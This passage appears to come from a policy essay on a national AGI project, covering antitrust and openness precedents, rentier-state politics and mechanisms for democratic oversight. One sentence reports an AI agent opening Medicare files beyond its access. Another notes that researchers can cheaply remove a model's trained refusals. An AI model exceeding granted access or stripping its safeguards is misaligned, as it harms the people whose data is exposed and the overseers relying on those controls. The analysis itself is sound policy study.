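The order freed 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents then in force. Bell had been charging royalties of 1% to 6% of sales. Inventors still had to cite any Bell patent they built on, so Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) could use citations to measure the effect in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. They matched 4,533 Bell patents with about 70,000 others from the same years and technologies that other inventors had cited equally often before the lawsuit. Citation rates for the two groups stayed similar until 1954. Then news spread that free licences were likely, and other companies began citing Bell's patents more often than the matched ones.

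Over five years, follow-on inventions rose by 17%. Start-ups and individual inventors produced 32% more, while large established companies produced only about 6% more. Big companies could already make deals with Bell, often by swapping patents, but new firms had no patents to swap. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with helping the independent semiconductor industry get started.

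In telecommunications, however, innovation didn't rise, although 42% of the patents were mainly useful there. Anyone could now make a telephone with Bell's technology, but Bell's local companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factories and refused to connect anyone else's phones, so a free licence was worth little to other manufacturers. In the journal version of the paper, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) also found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications.

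Citations are a rough measure, partly because patent examiners add some of them. Bell was also an unusual target, which is a more serious problem. As a regulated monopoly it had a secure income, and it could still charge reasonable royalties on new patents, so it had little reason to stop doing research. A government that threatened to open up every future AI model might deter the investors who fund them.

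### A state can direct research and publish it

In these four cases, central direction and openness came in nearly every combination.

| Case | Who directed the work | What outsiders could use | Where researchers found gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSRD | The government, through contracts | Little during the war; much of the knowledge afterwards | The funded places and fields, including firms that arrived later |
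| Space race | The government, through contracts | Public information about the programme; much of the engineering stayed with contractors | Space industries in the counties that already had the skills |
| Human genome | Public project and a private company | The public data at once; Celera's on its own terms | Research and diagnostic tests on the genes that were free from the start |
| Bell after 1956 | A private monopoly | All its existing patents | Mostly small and new firms outside telecommunications |

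The Human Genome Project is the best precedent for an open national AGI project. Governments set the goal, paid for the work in advance and gave away the result, so nobody had to recover the cost by restricting access. Governments could fund open AI models in the same way.

The Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion over thirteen years, while training one leading AI model may soon cost many times that. The genome project also had an end, after which scientists could use the same sequence for decades. A government that published an AI model would soon have to pay for another, or the published one would go out of date.

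Openness also doesn't deal with Kilgore's complaint about geography. Anyone could download a gene sequence, but a laboratory in Boston with fifty trained biologists could do more with it than a college in West Virginia. Spreading the ability to use a technology requires spending on people and equipment in more places, where each dollar might produce less research than it would in Boston. Gross and Sampat mention a political argument for spreading the money anyway, which is that voters in more places would then have a reason to support research spending.

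### Where AGI would be different

A scientist can copy a gene sequence for almost nothing and use it for years without telling anyone. AGI may instead reach most people as a service from a few data centres, and its owner could then set the price, forbid certain uses and cut customers off. AI companies already commonly ban customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model. Those terms resemble Celera's much more than the Human Genome Project's, even if the public can buy access cheaply.

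The failure in telecommunications may be the closest parallel to AGI. A small company might use an AGI to draft contracts for its customers, only for the AGI's owner to launch a competing service. A free licence to the owner's patents would hardly help the small company. It would need to run the model as cheaply and as fast as the owner does, and it would need customers who were free to choose it. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that free licences are not enough when one company also controls the market. For AGI, a government might have to guarantee equal access to computing or bar the developer from competing with its customers.

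In the Bell case, the Pentagon protected the monopoly because it needed Bell's laboratories. A government that relied on a single AGI developer for its defence would have an even stronger reason to leave that developer alone.

A delay could also affect AI differently from genes. Aschenbrenner would keep open models a couple of years behind the best, about the longest that Celera held any gene. The genome evidence suggests that even a short delay can have lasting effects. But AI users can skip an old model and start with the newest, whereas a gene neglected in 2001 is still the same gene in 2010. Lasting harm from a delay in AI would more likely come from companies that used their early access to take over whole markets before anyone else could enter.

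None of these studies measures the harm from misuse either. Bell's patents and the genome were fairly safe to share, but a powerful AI model might not be. A finding that openness increased innovation by 17% therefore isn't enough to show that a government should publish such a model.

The largest difference is in employment. After the war, people shared in the gains partly because growing firms hired them. Gross and Sampat report that in 1980, counties with OSRD-funded patents in an electrical industry had about 90% more jobs in that industry than counties without such patents. They advise caution with this figure because they lack pre-war employment data. New firms also needed engineers, who took their knowledge with them when they changed jobs. If an AGI can do the engineering, an open model might still let thousands of new firms start, but they could employ hardly anyone. A region that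 hosted the data centres might gain little besides construction work and tax revenue.

If competition among open models lowered prices, people would gain mainly as customers. Suppose all prices fall by 20%. Someone who still earns $50,000 can buy what used to cost $62,500. Someone whose pay falls by more than 20% is worse off despite the lower prices, and someone with no pay or other income gains nothing from them. Openness could stop a single developer from keeping most of the gains, but it would not give displaced workers an income, which would have to come from taxes, a public dividend or shares of their own.

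## Would a state funded by AI still answer to its citizens?

People who had lost their jobs to AI would depend on the government to protect whatever income replaced their wages, but the government would need them much less than it does now. Several writers argue that this would weaken democracy even if nobody cancelled an election or seized power.

### Why governments have needed their citizens

Governments have reasons to listen to their citizens besides the fear of losing an election. They get most of their money by taxing people who work, and those people can strike or emigrate. They also depend on officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate in ordinary times as well as during a coup. During the Vietnam War, young Americans argued that if they could be drafted at 18, they shouldn't have to wait until 21 to vote, and in 1971 a constitutional amendment lowered the voting age to 18.

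If taxes on AI replaced taxes on wages, and AI did most of the work of employees, officials and soldiers, citizens would have little to withhold from their government except their votes. The government would then lose less by ignoring them between elections or by making the elections unfair.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests that governments' need for their citizens' work and taxes may have done more than voting to keep governments accountable. South Korea and Taiwan had to invest in education while they were still dictatorships. The paper considers this a substantial reason why both became democracies two generations later. In the paper's milder scenario, crime falls and public services improve. Politicians still win elections, but they ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and the state can predict and prevent protests. This can happen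 without anyone planning it, because each government automates to save money and keep up with its rivals.

In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine describe the change as a loss of investment. A government builds schools and roads partly because they make people more productive, and productive people pay more tax. Once AI does the work more cheaply, educating a child no longer brings in revenue. Parents may still want human teachers, but the government will have less reason to pay for them. A country that taxed AI heavily to fund a basic income might also fall behind one that spent the money on more AI. Carvalho adds that advanced economies built their welfare states to prevent socialist revolutions. In his worst case, elites no longer need workers and have no incentive to support a basic income.

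Drago and Laine say that powerful people care about everyone else because other people make them money and can remove them from power. Automating jobs takes away only the first reason, so the argument depends on how well voting works when the powerful no longer need citizens economically. Americans kept their votes after the draft ended in 1973, but they were also still working and paying taxes, so that example doesn't show whether the vote is enough on its own.

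Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, worry about weak governments as well as strong ones. They use the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which a country stays free only while state and society are each strong enough to check the other. AGI could give the state so much power to watch and control people that it becomes a "despotic Leviathan". It could also make private groups so powerful that the state loses its authority, which leaves an "absent Leviathan". (Leviathan was the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state.)

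### How much of the money comes from workers

The US federal government raised $5,235 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), from the Congressional Budget Office. Individual income taxes brought in $2,656 billion, and payroll taxes, which fall on wages, brought in $1,748 billion. Together they made up most of the total:

(2,656 + 1,748) ÷ 5,235 ≈ 84%

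Drago and Laine suggest watching for when rich countries' revenues start to look like Saudi Arabia's, 75% of which they say comes from oil. The United States isn't close to that point, since corporate income taxes supplied about 9% of its revenue.

The 84% somewhat overstates the government's dependence on workers, because people also pay income tax on investments and business profits. A narrower measure is taxes withheld at source, which come mostly from pay. These made up $2,228 billion of the $3,320 billion in revenue for the first seven months of fiscal 2026, or 67%, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). Revenue for the full year rose to $5.4 trillion, and *After a summer of reorganizing public debt* (Pringle, 2026) credits much of the increase to income and payroll taxes.

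### What oil did to democracy

Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if it funds itself with income from a resource, usually oil, instead of taxing its people. These states are the best available test of the argument, though researchers disagree about what they show.

The political scientist Michael Ross published the standard case that oil harms democracy, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, in 2001. He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences such as income and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. Relying on oil exports as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would lower a country's score by about 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale. Ross found some support for three explanations: oil governments could keep taxes low and spend generously,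 they could pay for more repression, and their people were slower to move into the kinds of work that help them organise.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that countries did not, on average, become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. Some of their tests even suggested a small benefit to democracy. They thought that countries with oil might be undemocratic for older reasons, such as a long history of weak institutions, so they tracked how each country changed over time. Their data covered up to 168 countries, with some records going back to 1800.

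The two studies differ partly because they make different comparisons. Ross mostly compared countries with one another, so he could have mistaken a lasting national difference for an effect of oil. Haber and Menaldo controlled for those differences, but the long period they studied included decades when foreign companies owned most of the oil and local governments got little of the money. In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Andersen reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil did hinder moves to democracy from about 1980, after governments had nationalised their oil industries. This explanation is reasonable, though it would be more convincing if Ross had predicted the date before seeing the data. The finding also concerns dictatorships that stay dictatorships, and is much weaker evidence about whether an established democracy would collapse.

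Some rulers treat people they don't need far better than others do. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a person from 1995 to 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births to 9, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is therefore wrong to claim that most Omanis live in abject poverty.

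Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan had faced a long rebellion in the south. AI could remove that fear by making revolts easier to detect and put down. Bahrain already recruits many of its police abroad, including from Pakistan. These officers have fewer ties to the protesters they face than local officers would, and machines doing the same job would have no ties to them at all.

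Even generous rulers can leave their citizens with little power. Kuwaitis pay no income tax, and most who have jobs work for the state. In May 2024 the emir dissolved their elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

### Norway's fund and Alaska's dividend

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the problem. It had been a stable democracy for more than sixty years when companies found large amounts of oil there in 1969. The state puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and only parliament can move money from the fund into the budget. Since 2001, governments have followed a rule to spend, on average, no more than the fund's expected return, which they now put at 3% a year. Drago and Laine value the fund at over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 a person, so 3% is more than $9,000 each. Norwegians get no individual payment,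 and they argue about how to spend the money as they would about any other part of the budget.

A country probably copes better with a windfall if it is already a democracy when the money arrives. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for the United States, which would also be a democracy before it had AGI. But in Norway, oil replaced only about 30% of tax revenue, by Drago and Laine's figures, and the country still needed its workers, officials and soldiers. Its experience is good evidence that a democracy can handle a windfall, but much weaker evidence that it can do without its citizens' work.

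Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from a permanent fund. A 1976 amendment to the state constitution requires at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties to go into the fund. The dividend gives residents a reason to vote to protect it. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could spend some of the fund's earnings on government, and about 83% said no.

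Those voters have not always won. When oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut the 2016 dividend from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. The constitution protects the fund's principal but doesn't guarantee a payment, and in 2017 the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Mike Dunleavy won the next election for governor after promising full dividends. He then made deep cuts to public spending, including funding for the state university, and faced a campaign to remove him. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one, although prices had more than tripled.

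Alaska's voters made it hard to abolish the dividend, but not to shrink it. It also set people who wanted a bigger payment against people who wanted better schools. Norway's arrangement avoids some of this conflict, but no Norwegian can point to a sum that the government owes them personally.

### A state project or taxed companies

A government would have less need to tax wages whether it sold AI services through a national project or taxed private AI companies. *Position* predicts that a state that lives on taxes from AI will lose its reason to look after citizens, and calls for governments to pass a tax on AI companies before that happens. Keeping the companies private would therefore not solve the problem.

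A government that owned the AI companies could become independent of taxpayers sooner than one that only taxed them. Income and payroll taxes raised $4.4 trillion in 2025. For a 21% tax on profits to replace that, AI companies would have to earn about $21 trillion a year, more than two-thirds of what the US economy produced in 2025. If the government owned the whole industry, profits of $4.4 trillion would be enough. The gap would narrow if Congress raised the tax rate or if shareholders paid tax on their dividends, but a government that collected all the profit would still need the companies to earn less.

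Private owners can also withhold the money, at least for a while, by suing, lobbying, moving profits abroad or not investing. This gives them leverage over the government that citizens don't share. Ireland, where a few American companies pay much of the corporation tax, spent years in court arguing that Apple did not owe it about €13 billion. It lost in 2024 and had to collect the tax. A government that got most of its revenue from three AI companies might be just as reluctant to upset them. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would bring a country closer to Bullock, Hammond and Krier's absent Leviathan.

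Under private ownership, different people control the money and the AI systems. A president who wanted to use AI against opponents would need a company's help, and the company might refuse, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026. In a state-owned project, the same officials could control the revenue, the systems that did the government's work and those that enforced its orders. Citizens would then have no powerful outsider who might side with them, even out of self-interest.

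The protection that private ownership offers depends on courts that can stop the state from taking a company. Private ownership of Russia's oil allowed Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the head of the oil company Yukos, to become a rival to the president, and he had been funding opposition parties. Russian authorities arrested him in October 2003. They gave Yukos enormous tax bills, and most of its assets ended up with a state-owned company.

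The history of oil gives some support to the view that state ownership is worse for democracy, since Andersen and Ross found that oil harmed democracy only after the nationalisations of the 1970s. But oil prices also soared in that decade, so the harm may have come more from the size of the windfall than from who owned the wells. Norway owns two-thirds of its largest oil company and taxes the private ones heavily, and it is still a democracy.

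A state project would therefore probably threaten citizens' leverage more than taxing private companies would, if the state kept the profits and ran the systems itself. The congressional commission's plan would work through contracts, so it could leave the profits and the systems with the companies, which would be closer to taxing them. A public stake without voting rights would give the state more income but no more control of the systems.

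### Can a legal claim replace economic need?

One way to protect citizens would be to pay them the income from AI before the government could spend it. Todd Moss, of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, proposed this approach for oil income in 2011. The state would distribute the income to citizens in equal shares and then tax some of it back. The government would still have to ask people for money, and they would notice how it was spent. Kalash would also keep the returns from a public stake out of the general budget, but he would prefer to spend much of the money on things like retraining and public computing.

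A citizen's claim to a share of AI wealth is only as strong as the law behind it. Alaska's dividend rests on an ordinary statute, and one governor could halve it. A constitutional right would be harder to remove, and shares that each citizen owned outright might be harder still, because the government would have to pay compensation for taking them. But people can sell shares. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply because they needed the cash. A ban on selling would prevent this, but it would make the shares more like a pension than property.

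Pensions are good evidence against the leverage argument. Most retired Americans no longer work, and the country doesn't need them as soldiers, yet the Congressional Budget Office puts Social Security spending at $1.575 trillion in 2025, more than a fifth of the federal total. The Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that people have no property right to future benefits, so Congress could cut those benefits. It rarely has, because pensioners vote and most workers expect to become pensioners. If nearly everyone lived on an AI dividend, even more voters would defend it.

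However, pensioners vote in elections that a government would find very hard to cancel, because younger people could stop working, stop paying taxes or refuse to enforce the decision. Pensioners benefit from that leverage but have little of their own. If nobody had such leverage, the dividend would depend on elections, and the elections would depend on officials and security forces that might be mostly machines.

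In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine accept that incentives don't fully determine what a society does, since its culture and institutions can resist them for a long time. They still think people should worry about any arrangement that leaves them comfortable but powerless, and they want developers to build AI that keeps people economically useful. A public programme like Chessen and Martell's, which would teach workers and small firms to use AI, fits that aim better than a secret project to build the most capable system. But it can only help while people using AI are still more economically valuable than AI alone.

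After that, the law could still reserve some jobs for people. Human police officers, soldiers and tax officials could refuse an illegal order, which is a protection that a guaranteed income would not give citizens. But requiring humans in these jobs would cost more and might leave the country's forces slower than a rival's, so every government would be under pressure to repeal the law.

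## What would keep a national project under democratic control?

Like any other limit on a national AGI project, a law that kept people in these jobs would help only while the government obeyed it. The atomic programme is the closest precedent, because the United States built the bomb in secret and then tried to bring it under ordinary law.

### How Congress paid for a bomb it didn't know about

At first, officials paid for the atomic bomb with money that Congress had approved for other purposes, such as the work of the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 they feared that Germany was ahead, and they needed much more. According to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson, seven or eight lawmakers learned the secret, and $800 million went into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production". One senator got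 a phone call an hour before his briefing and was told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Edmondson searched the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who had asked about the item. The National Constitution Center's *On this day FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* says the leaders told other members that the money was for the war effort and could not be questioned.

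Some members of Congress asked about the project anyway. In February 1945 Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, warned his superior in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that Congress was growing restless. The project had spent $1.2 billion and employed 120,000 people, and constituents were passing on rumours of waste. The War Department had already refused to let a committee under Senator Harry Truman inspect the plant at Pasco, Washington, and Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan, was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson recommended showing Engel a rough breakdown of the spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would "satisfy him for the time being".

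Engel sat on the subcommittee that handled military spending, so he had a right to ask. He eventually visited the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, apparently after Roosevelt's death. Congress had full legal power over the money throughout, but that power was of little use to members who didn't know what they were funding. A government today could hardly hide the existence of an AGI project, but it could still hide what the systems can do and who gives them orders. An overseer would need that information far more than the cost of the roads.

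### What the 1946 Act changed, and what it kept

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president nominated and the Senate confirmed. A military liaison committee could take disagreements with the Commission to the secretary of war or the navy, who could take them to the president.

The Act also created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from each chamber belonging to one party. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee's account of its own work (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1974) lists technical consultants among its staff and describes a 1963 change that required Congress to authorise the Commission's entire budget in advance.

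However, Congress kept the state's monopoly. The government owned all the fissionable material in the country and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Congress also made secrecy automatic. Normally an official has to decide that a document is secret, but under the Act, all data on making atomic weapons, or on producing fissionable material and using it for power, counted as "restricted data" until the Commission released it. Anyone who disclosed it in order to injure the United States could be sentenced to death. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information* describes this as a continuation of the Manhattan Project's "comprehensive, rigid controls".

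These rules could apply to people who had never worked for the government. In 1979 officials persuaded a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together from public sources. They dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

The joint committee's record is mixed too. It was far better informed than Congress had been during the war, but it became an advocate for the programme it was overseeing. Its own account lists the hydrogen bomb among the projects it "expedited and supported". In 1949 the Commission's scientific advisers and most of its commissioners opposed a crash programme to build that bomb, but Brien McMahon, the senator who chaired the joint committee, pressed for it. President Truman approved the work in January 1950, and the public took almost no part in the decision.

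Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in 1977. The US Code now requires the energy secretary to keep the ordinary congressional committees informed.

### Citizens or guardians

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought Americans had given up control of nuclear strategy to a small group of officials and experts. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he contrasted democracy with *guardianship*, the idea, going back to Plato, that people with superior knowledge and virtue should rule. Guardianship has an obvious appeal when the subject is very technical and a mistake could kill millions.

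Dahl replied that a good decision takes moral judgement as well as technical knowledge, and that experts have no special claim to moral judgement. A physicist can estimate how many people a warhead would kill, but that doesn't make her better than anyone else at deciding whether killing them could be justified. Judgements about risk are partly moral too, since somebody has to decide how small a chance of disaster is acceptable. Dahl accepted that a democracy can delegate decisions like warhead design to experts, as long as its citizens understand enough to take those decisions back.

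Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes a board that shows how hard it is to draw this line. Congress would let a civilian board of technical experts approve or block each larger training run and the main uses of a new model inside the project. She would confine the board to technical safety as far as possible, though she concedes that the boundary isn't sharp. But she would also let the board decide how much risk is acceptable, and on Dahl's argument elected representatives should make that decision. Congress could instead set the limit and leave the experts to judge whether a model meets it.

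Guardians can also work for private companies. OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had opened Medicare files, but it didn't tell Australia's government until 10 September, at least ten days later. Australians had no say in the delay. A national project could keep such incidents secret for much longer, but leaving AI to companies would not make disclosure automatic.

### Seven conditions

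In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner asks how the checks and balances on a government project would work, and says that "scarcely any attention has gone into figuring this out". The history and recent proposals most naturally suggest seven conditions for keeping such a project under democratic control.

| Condition | Failure it addresses | Who enforces it | How someone could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
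| A founding law with an expiry date | The project outlives the reason for it | Congress, by declining to renew it | Congress renews it out of habit |
| Senate-confirmed leaders | The president picks loyalists | The Senate | The president dismisses them and appoints acting replacements |
| Cleared overseers in Congress and the courts, with their own technical staff | Overseers don't know what is happening, or can't judge it | Committees and judges | Officials withhold information, or the overseers become supporters |
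| No lobbying, advertising or buying media | The project influences the people who control it | Auditors and courts | Contractors or the White House do it instead |
| Published rules on whose instructions the systems obey | A model secretly serves one person | Independent testers | Someone retrains the model |
| Guaranteed public access | The project keeps the best AI for itself | Courts, when users sue | Officials cut off the service or raise the price |
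| Gains allocated by law | Leaders reward their friends | The Treasury, auditors and courts | A later Congress changes the shares, or a president withholds the money |

The expiry date matters because it changes who has to win a vote. To end a permanent project against the president's wishes, Congress would have to override a veto, so the president and 34 senators could keep it going. If the law expired, its supporters would need a majority of the House, usually 60 senators, and the president to renew it, so 41 senators could end the project by blocking renewal.

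Expiration dates have worked for some American laws but not others. Congress let the law on independent prosecutors expire in 1999, after both parties had come to dislike it. But when 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, Congress kept them alive. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in 2020. The model weights would still exist after a national project's founding law expired, so that law would have to state who takes custody of them.

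The Constitution already contains a stricter version of this idea. Congress can't fund the army for more than two years at a time. A similar limit would be useful for an AGI project only if the project needed the money. One that sold AI services could soon fund itself, so its income should go to the Treasury.

Hastings-Woodhouse would model the project's leadership on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the government's nuclear weapons plants. The board has up to five members, no more than three from one party, and the law requires them to be experts in nuclear safety. The Department of Energy has to respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AGI board's decisions to be binding, and would require a supermajority for those that would be hard to reverse.

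She also suggests a special inspector general, like the one Congress created to audit the reconstruction of Afghanistan. The office would need better protection than inspectors general have now. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the notice the law required. Eight sued, and a federal judge agreed that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them.

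Overseers also need people who can explain what they're looking at. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, learned about a secret surveillance programme. He wrote to the vice president that he couldn't evaluate it, because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and couldn't consult his staff. A member of Congress with security clearance but no engineers to consult would have the same problem overseeing an AGI project.

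Judges would need similar help. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, usually hears only the government's side. Since 2015 it has been able to consult a panel of outside advisers when a case raises a new question of law. A court for the AGI project could have permanent technical advisers and someone whose job is to argue against the government.

Much of what overseers learn will come from the project's staff. Hastings-Woodhouse would copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel reviews an employee's technical objection, ideally with members from outside that employee's chain of command. The employee could stay anonymous by having a representative present the case. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants contractors to have the same protection from retaliation as government employees, which would be essential if the project worked mainly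 through AI companies. A panel that reported only to the project's leaders would do little to check them, so staff would need a direct route to Congress.

Forethought suggests the ban on lobbying and advertising, as well as limits on the project's right to make money. Federal agencies already face similar rules, but enforcement is weak. In 2015 Congress's auditors found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken them with a social media campaign for its own water regulation, and the agency disagreed. An AGI project might not need a campaign, because if millions of people asked its model for advice every day, the model's ordinary answers could favour the project. The ban would have to cover those answers too.

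Rules on whose instructions the models obey would help detect this. They should list who may instruct a model, whose instructions take priority and which orders it must refuse, even if they come from the president. AI companies already publish similar documents. But publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model follows it, so independent testers would need access to the weights and training records to check.

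The seven conditions help journalists least. None of them reverses the automatic secrecy introduced by the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, so a reporter could commit a crime by describing how the project worked. Congress could require an official to justify each secret, and let the secrecy expire after a few years unless an official justified it again.

### A project that stops at pre-training

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on a single Western project, has sketched a plan that would build several of these limits into the project's role. The project would only pre-train a model and test it for catastrophic risks. Pre-training is the first and traditionally most expensive stage of building a model, in which the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. More than five private companies would then adapt the project's model, build products with it and compete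 to sell them.

The project could do further training only for its own research and safety tests. It would have no customers to overcharge and no large profits to spend on lobbying. Since no other Western developer could pre-train a larger model, companies would have less reason to neglect safety in order to build one first.

The plan would also avoid the problem with Bell's free telephone patents, which were worth little to other manufacturers because Bell favoured its own equipment. A pre-training project would have no products to favour. But it would be the only supplier of new models, so the law would have to set its prices and require it to treat all the companies alike.

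A bigger difficulty is that Davidson would let the project build AI agents to do its research. An agent that can run a laboratory could probably help plan a political campaign or a cyberattack, using the same weights. The project's leaders would therefore have a very capable system that nobody else had, and inspectors would have to watch what they did with it. Davidson himself thinks more work is needed to find out whether anyone could reliably limit the project in this way.

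The boundary between pre-training and later training may not last, either. Developers now use far more computing for later training than they used to. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much computing for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting things right, as for pre-training. If later stages come to produce most of a model's ability, the companies would have more power and would probably start racing each other again.

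The plan also leaves open where the companies would run the model. If it stayed on the project's servers, the government could guard it well but could also cut off everyone's access. Giving each company its own copy would prevent any official from withdrawing the model quickly, but spies would have more places to steal it from.

### An emergency order

Suppose the project exists and all seven conditions are in law. A month before the law expires, a cyberattack shuts down hospitals in several states. The president declares an emergency, suspends public access to the AI and orders the project to continue for another two years.

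Public access would probably fail first. If the president suspended it, anyone who used the model through the project's servers would lose it within minutes. Users could sue, but judges are reluctant to overrule a president on national security during an attack. Only people with their own copies of the weights could keep using the model. But a ban on all suspensions would be foolish, because the attackers could be using the model and the president might be right to suspend access.

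A better rule would let the president suspend access for a week and require Congress to approve anything longer. Existing American law instead puts the burden on Congress to end an emergency. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress do this without the president's signature, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision made that kind of vote invalid, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. Under South Korea's stricter constitution, a simple majority of parliament can require the president to lift martial law, which is why lawmakers could stop Yoon within hours.

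Courts would probably uphold the expiry date despite the president's order. The Supreme Court has held that a president can't change a statute alone, and spending money after the authority for it has run out is generally illegal. But the 1946 Act allowed the president to exempt particular actions of the Commission from the laws on government contracts whenever he considered it essential to defence. A similar clause covering every requirement in an AGI law would make the expiry date nearly worthless.

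But Congress might extend the expiry date. Three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it authorised military force against those responsible, with only one member voting against. That law had no expiry date, and presidents were still relying on it more than twenty years later. The Senate passed the Patriot Act the following month by 98 votes to 1. An expiry date therefore protects well against a president acting alone, but much less well against a frightened legislature. Congress could limit any emergency extension to 60 days, but in a crisis it could change that limit too.

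The Senate-confirmed director could refuse the order. In October 1973 President Nixon told his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned, but the next official in line carried out the order. The public outcry helped start the impeachment inquiry that led to Nixon's resignation. A director's refusal might likewise alert the public to the order even if it failed to stop it.

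The cleared overseers would do the same job better if the president tried to keep the order secret. Members of Congress can't be prosecuted for what they say in official proceedings. Senator Mike Gravel used that protection in 1971, when he read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record.

The rules on instructions could hold for a while. If engineers had trained the systems to stop working if Congress let the law expire, a presidential order wouldn't be enough to keep them running. But whoever controlled the weights could retrain the systems, and researchers have often removed a model's trained refusals quickly and cheaply. The condition would therefore hold only if retraining required someone else's permission.

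Neither order directly affects the ban on lobbying or the division of the gains. But the ban and the division would matter in the following weeks, when the president might want the AI to defend the extension or offer every household a bonus for its patience.

### Rules that a powerful project could drop

Hadshar and Davidson object that a powerful project could ignore its own rules, and their objection applies to every safeguard on the list. They write that such safeguards would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". A project that dropped them would not lose customers to a rival.

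A national project could escape democratic control even without wicked leaders. Each exception to oversight could have a sensible reason, such as a foreign threat or a safety problem, and by then Congress might rely on the project for the country's defence and much of its revenue. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board could stop a dangerous model, but it couldn't stop a president from using a safe one for a bad purpose. She says that the concentration of power is outside the scope of her proposals.

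Nuclear history gives some reason to think a national AGI project could be kept under democratic control. Congress used ordinary legislation to end the state's monopoly on owning reactors in 1954 and to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission, which had by then built thousands of bombs, in 1974. The Commission could not resist because its bombs gave it no power over Congress. An AGI project could have much more power over Congress, so it is harder to assume that it would obey.

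Outside rivals are the best reply to the objection because they don't depend on the project keeping its promises, but a single project removes them. Keeping outsiders from falling far behind is a partial substitute. One way to limit a leading developer's lead, suggested by Forethought, is to make it sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the *effective compute* of its best one. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as additional chips. Epoch AI estimates that in recent years the computing used for leading models has grown about fourfold a year, while algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together these multiply effective compute by about 12 a year, so a tenfold gap is about 11 months of progress.

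Basing the release rule on effective compute rather than a fixed delay would help keep outsiders from falling further behind if research sped up. If AIs made research ten times faster, developers could increase effective compute tenfold in about a month, so a rule that released models after 11 months would leave outsiders far behind. But the project would measure its own effective compute, and it could still stop selling. Outsiders would then have only what they already had, which might be enough to expose an abuse but probably not to resist it for long.

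Another reply is to divide technical control, so that an order alone isn't enough to break the rules. MacAskill would split the weights among allied governments, and the same method could work within one country. For example, the project could encrypt the weights and divide the key among the director, the oversight board, a court and the two parties' leaders in Congress. Mathematicians have known since 1979 how to split a key among five holders so that any three can use it but any two learn nothing about it.

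The number of keys involves a trade-off. Suppose that each holder has a 30% chance of giving in to an improper order and a 90% chance of responding in time to a proper one, independently of the others:

| Keys needed | Chance that an improper order succeeds | Chance that a proper order succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One holder's | 30% | 90% |
| Any three of five | 16% | 99% |
| All five | 0.2% | 59% |

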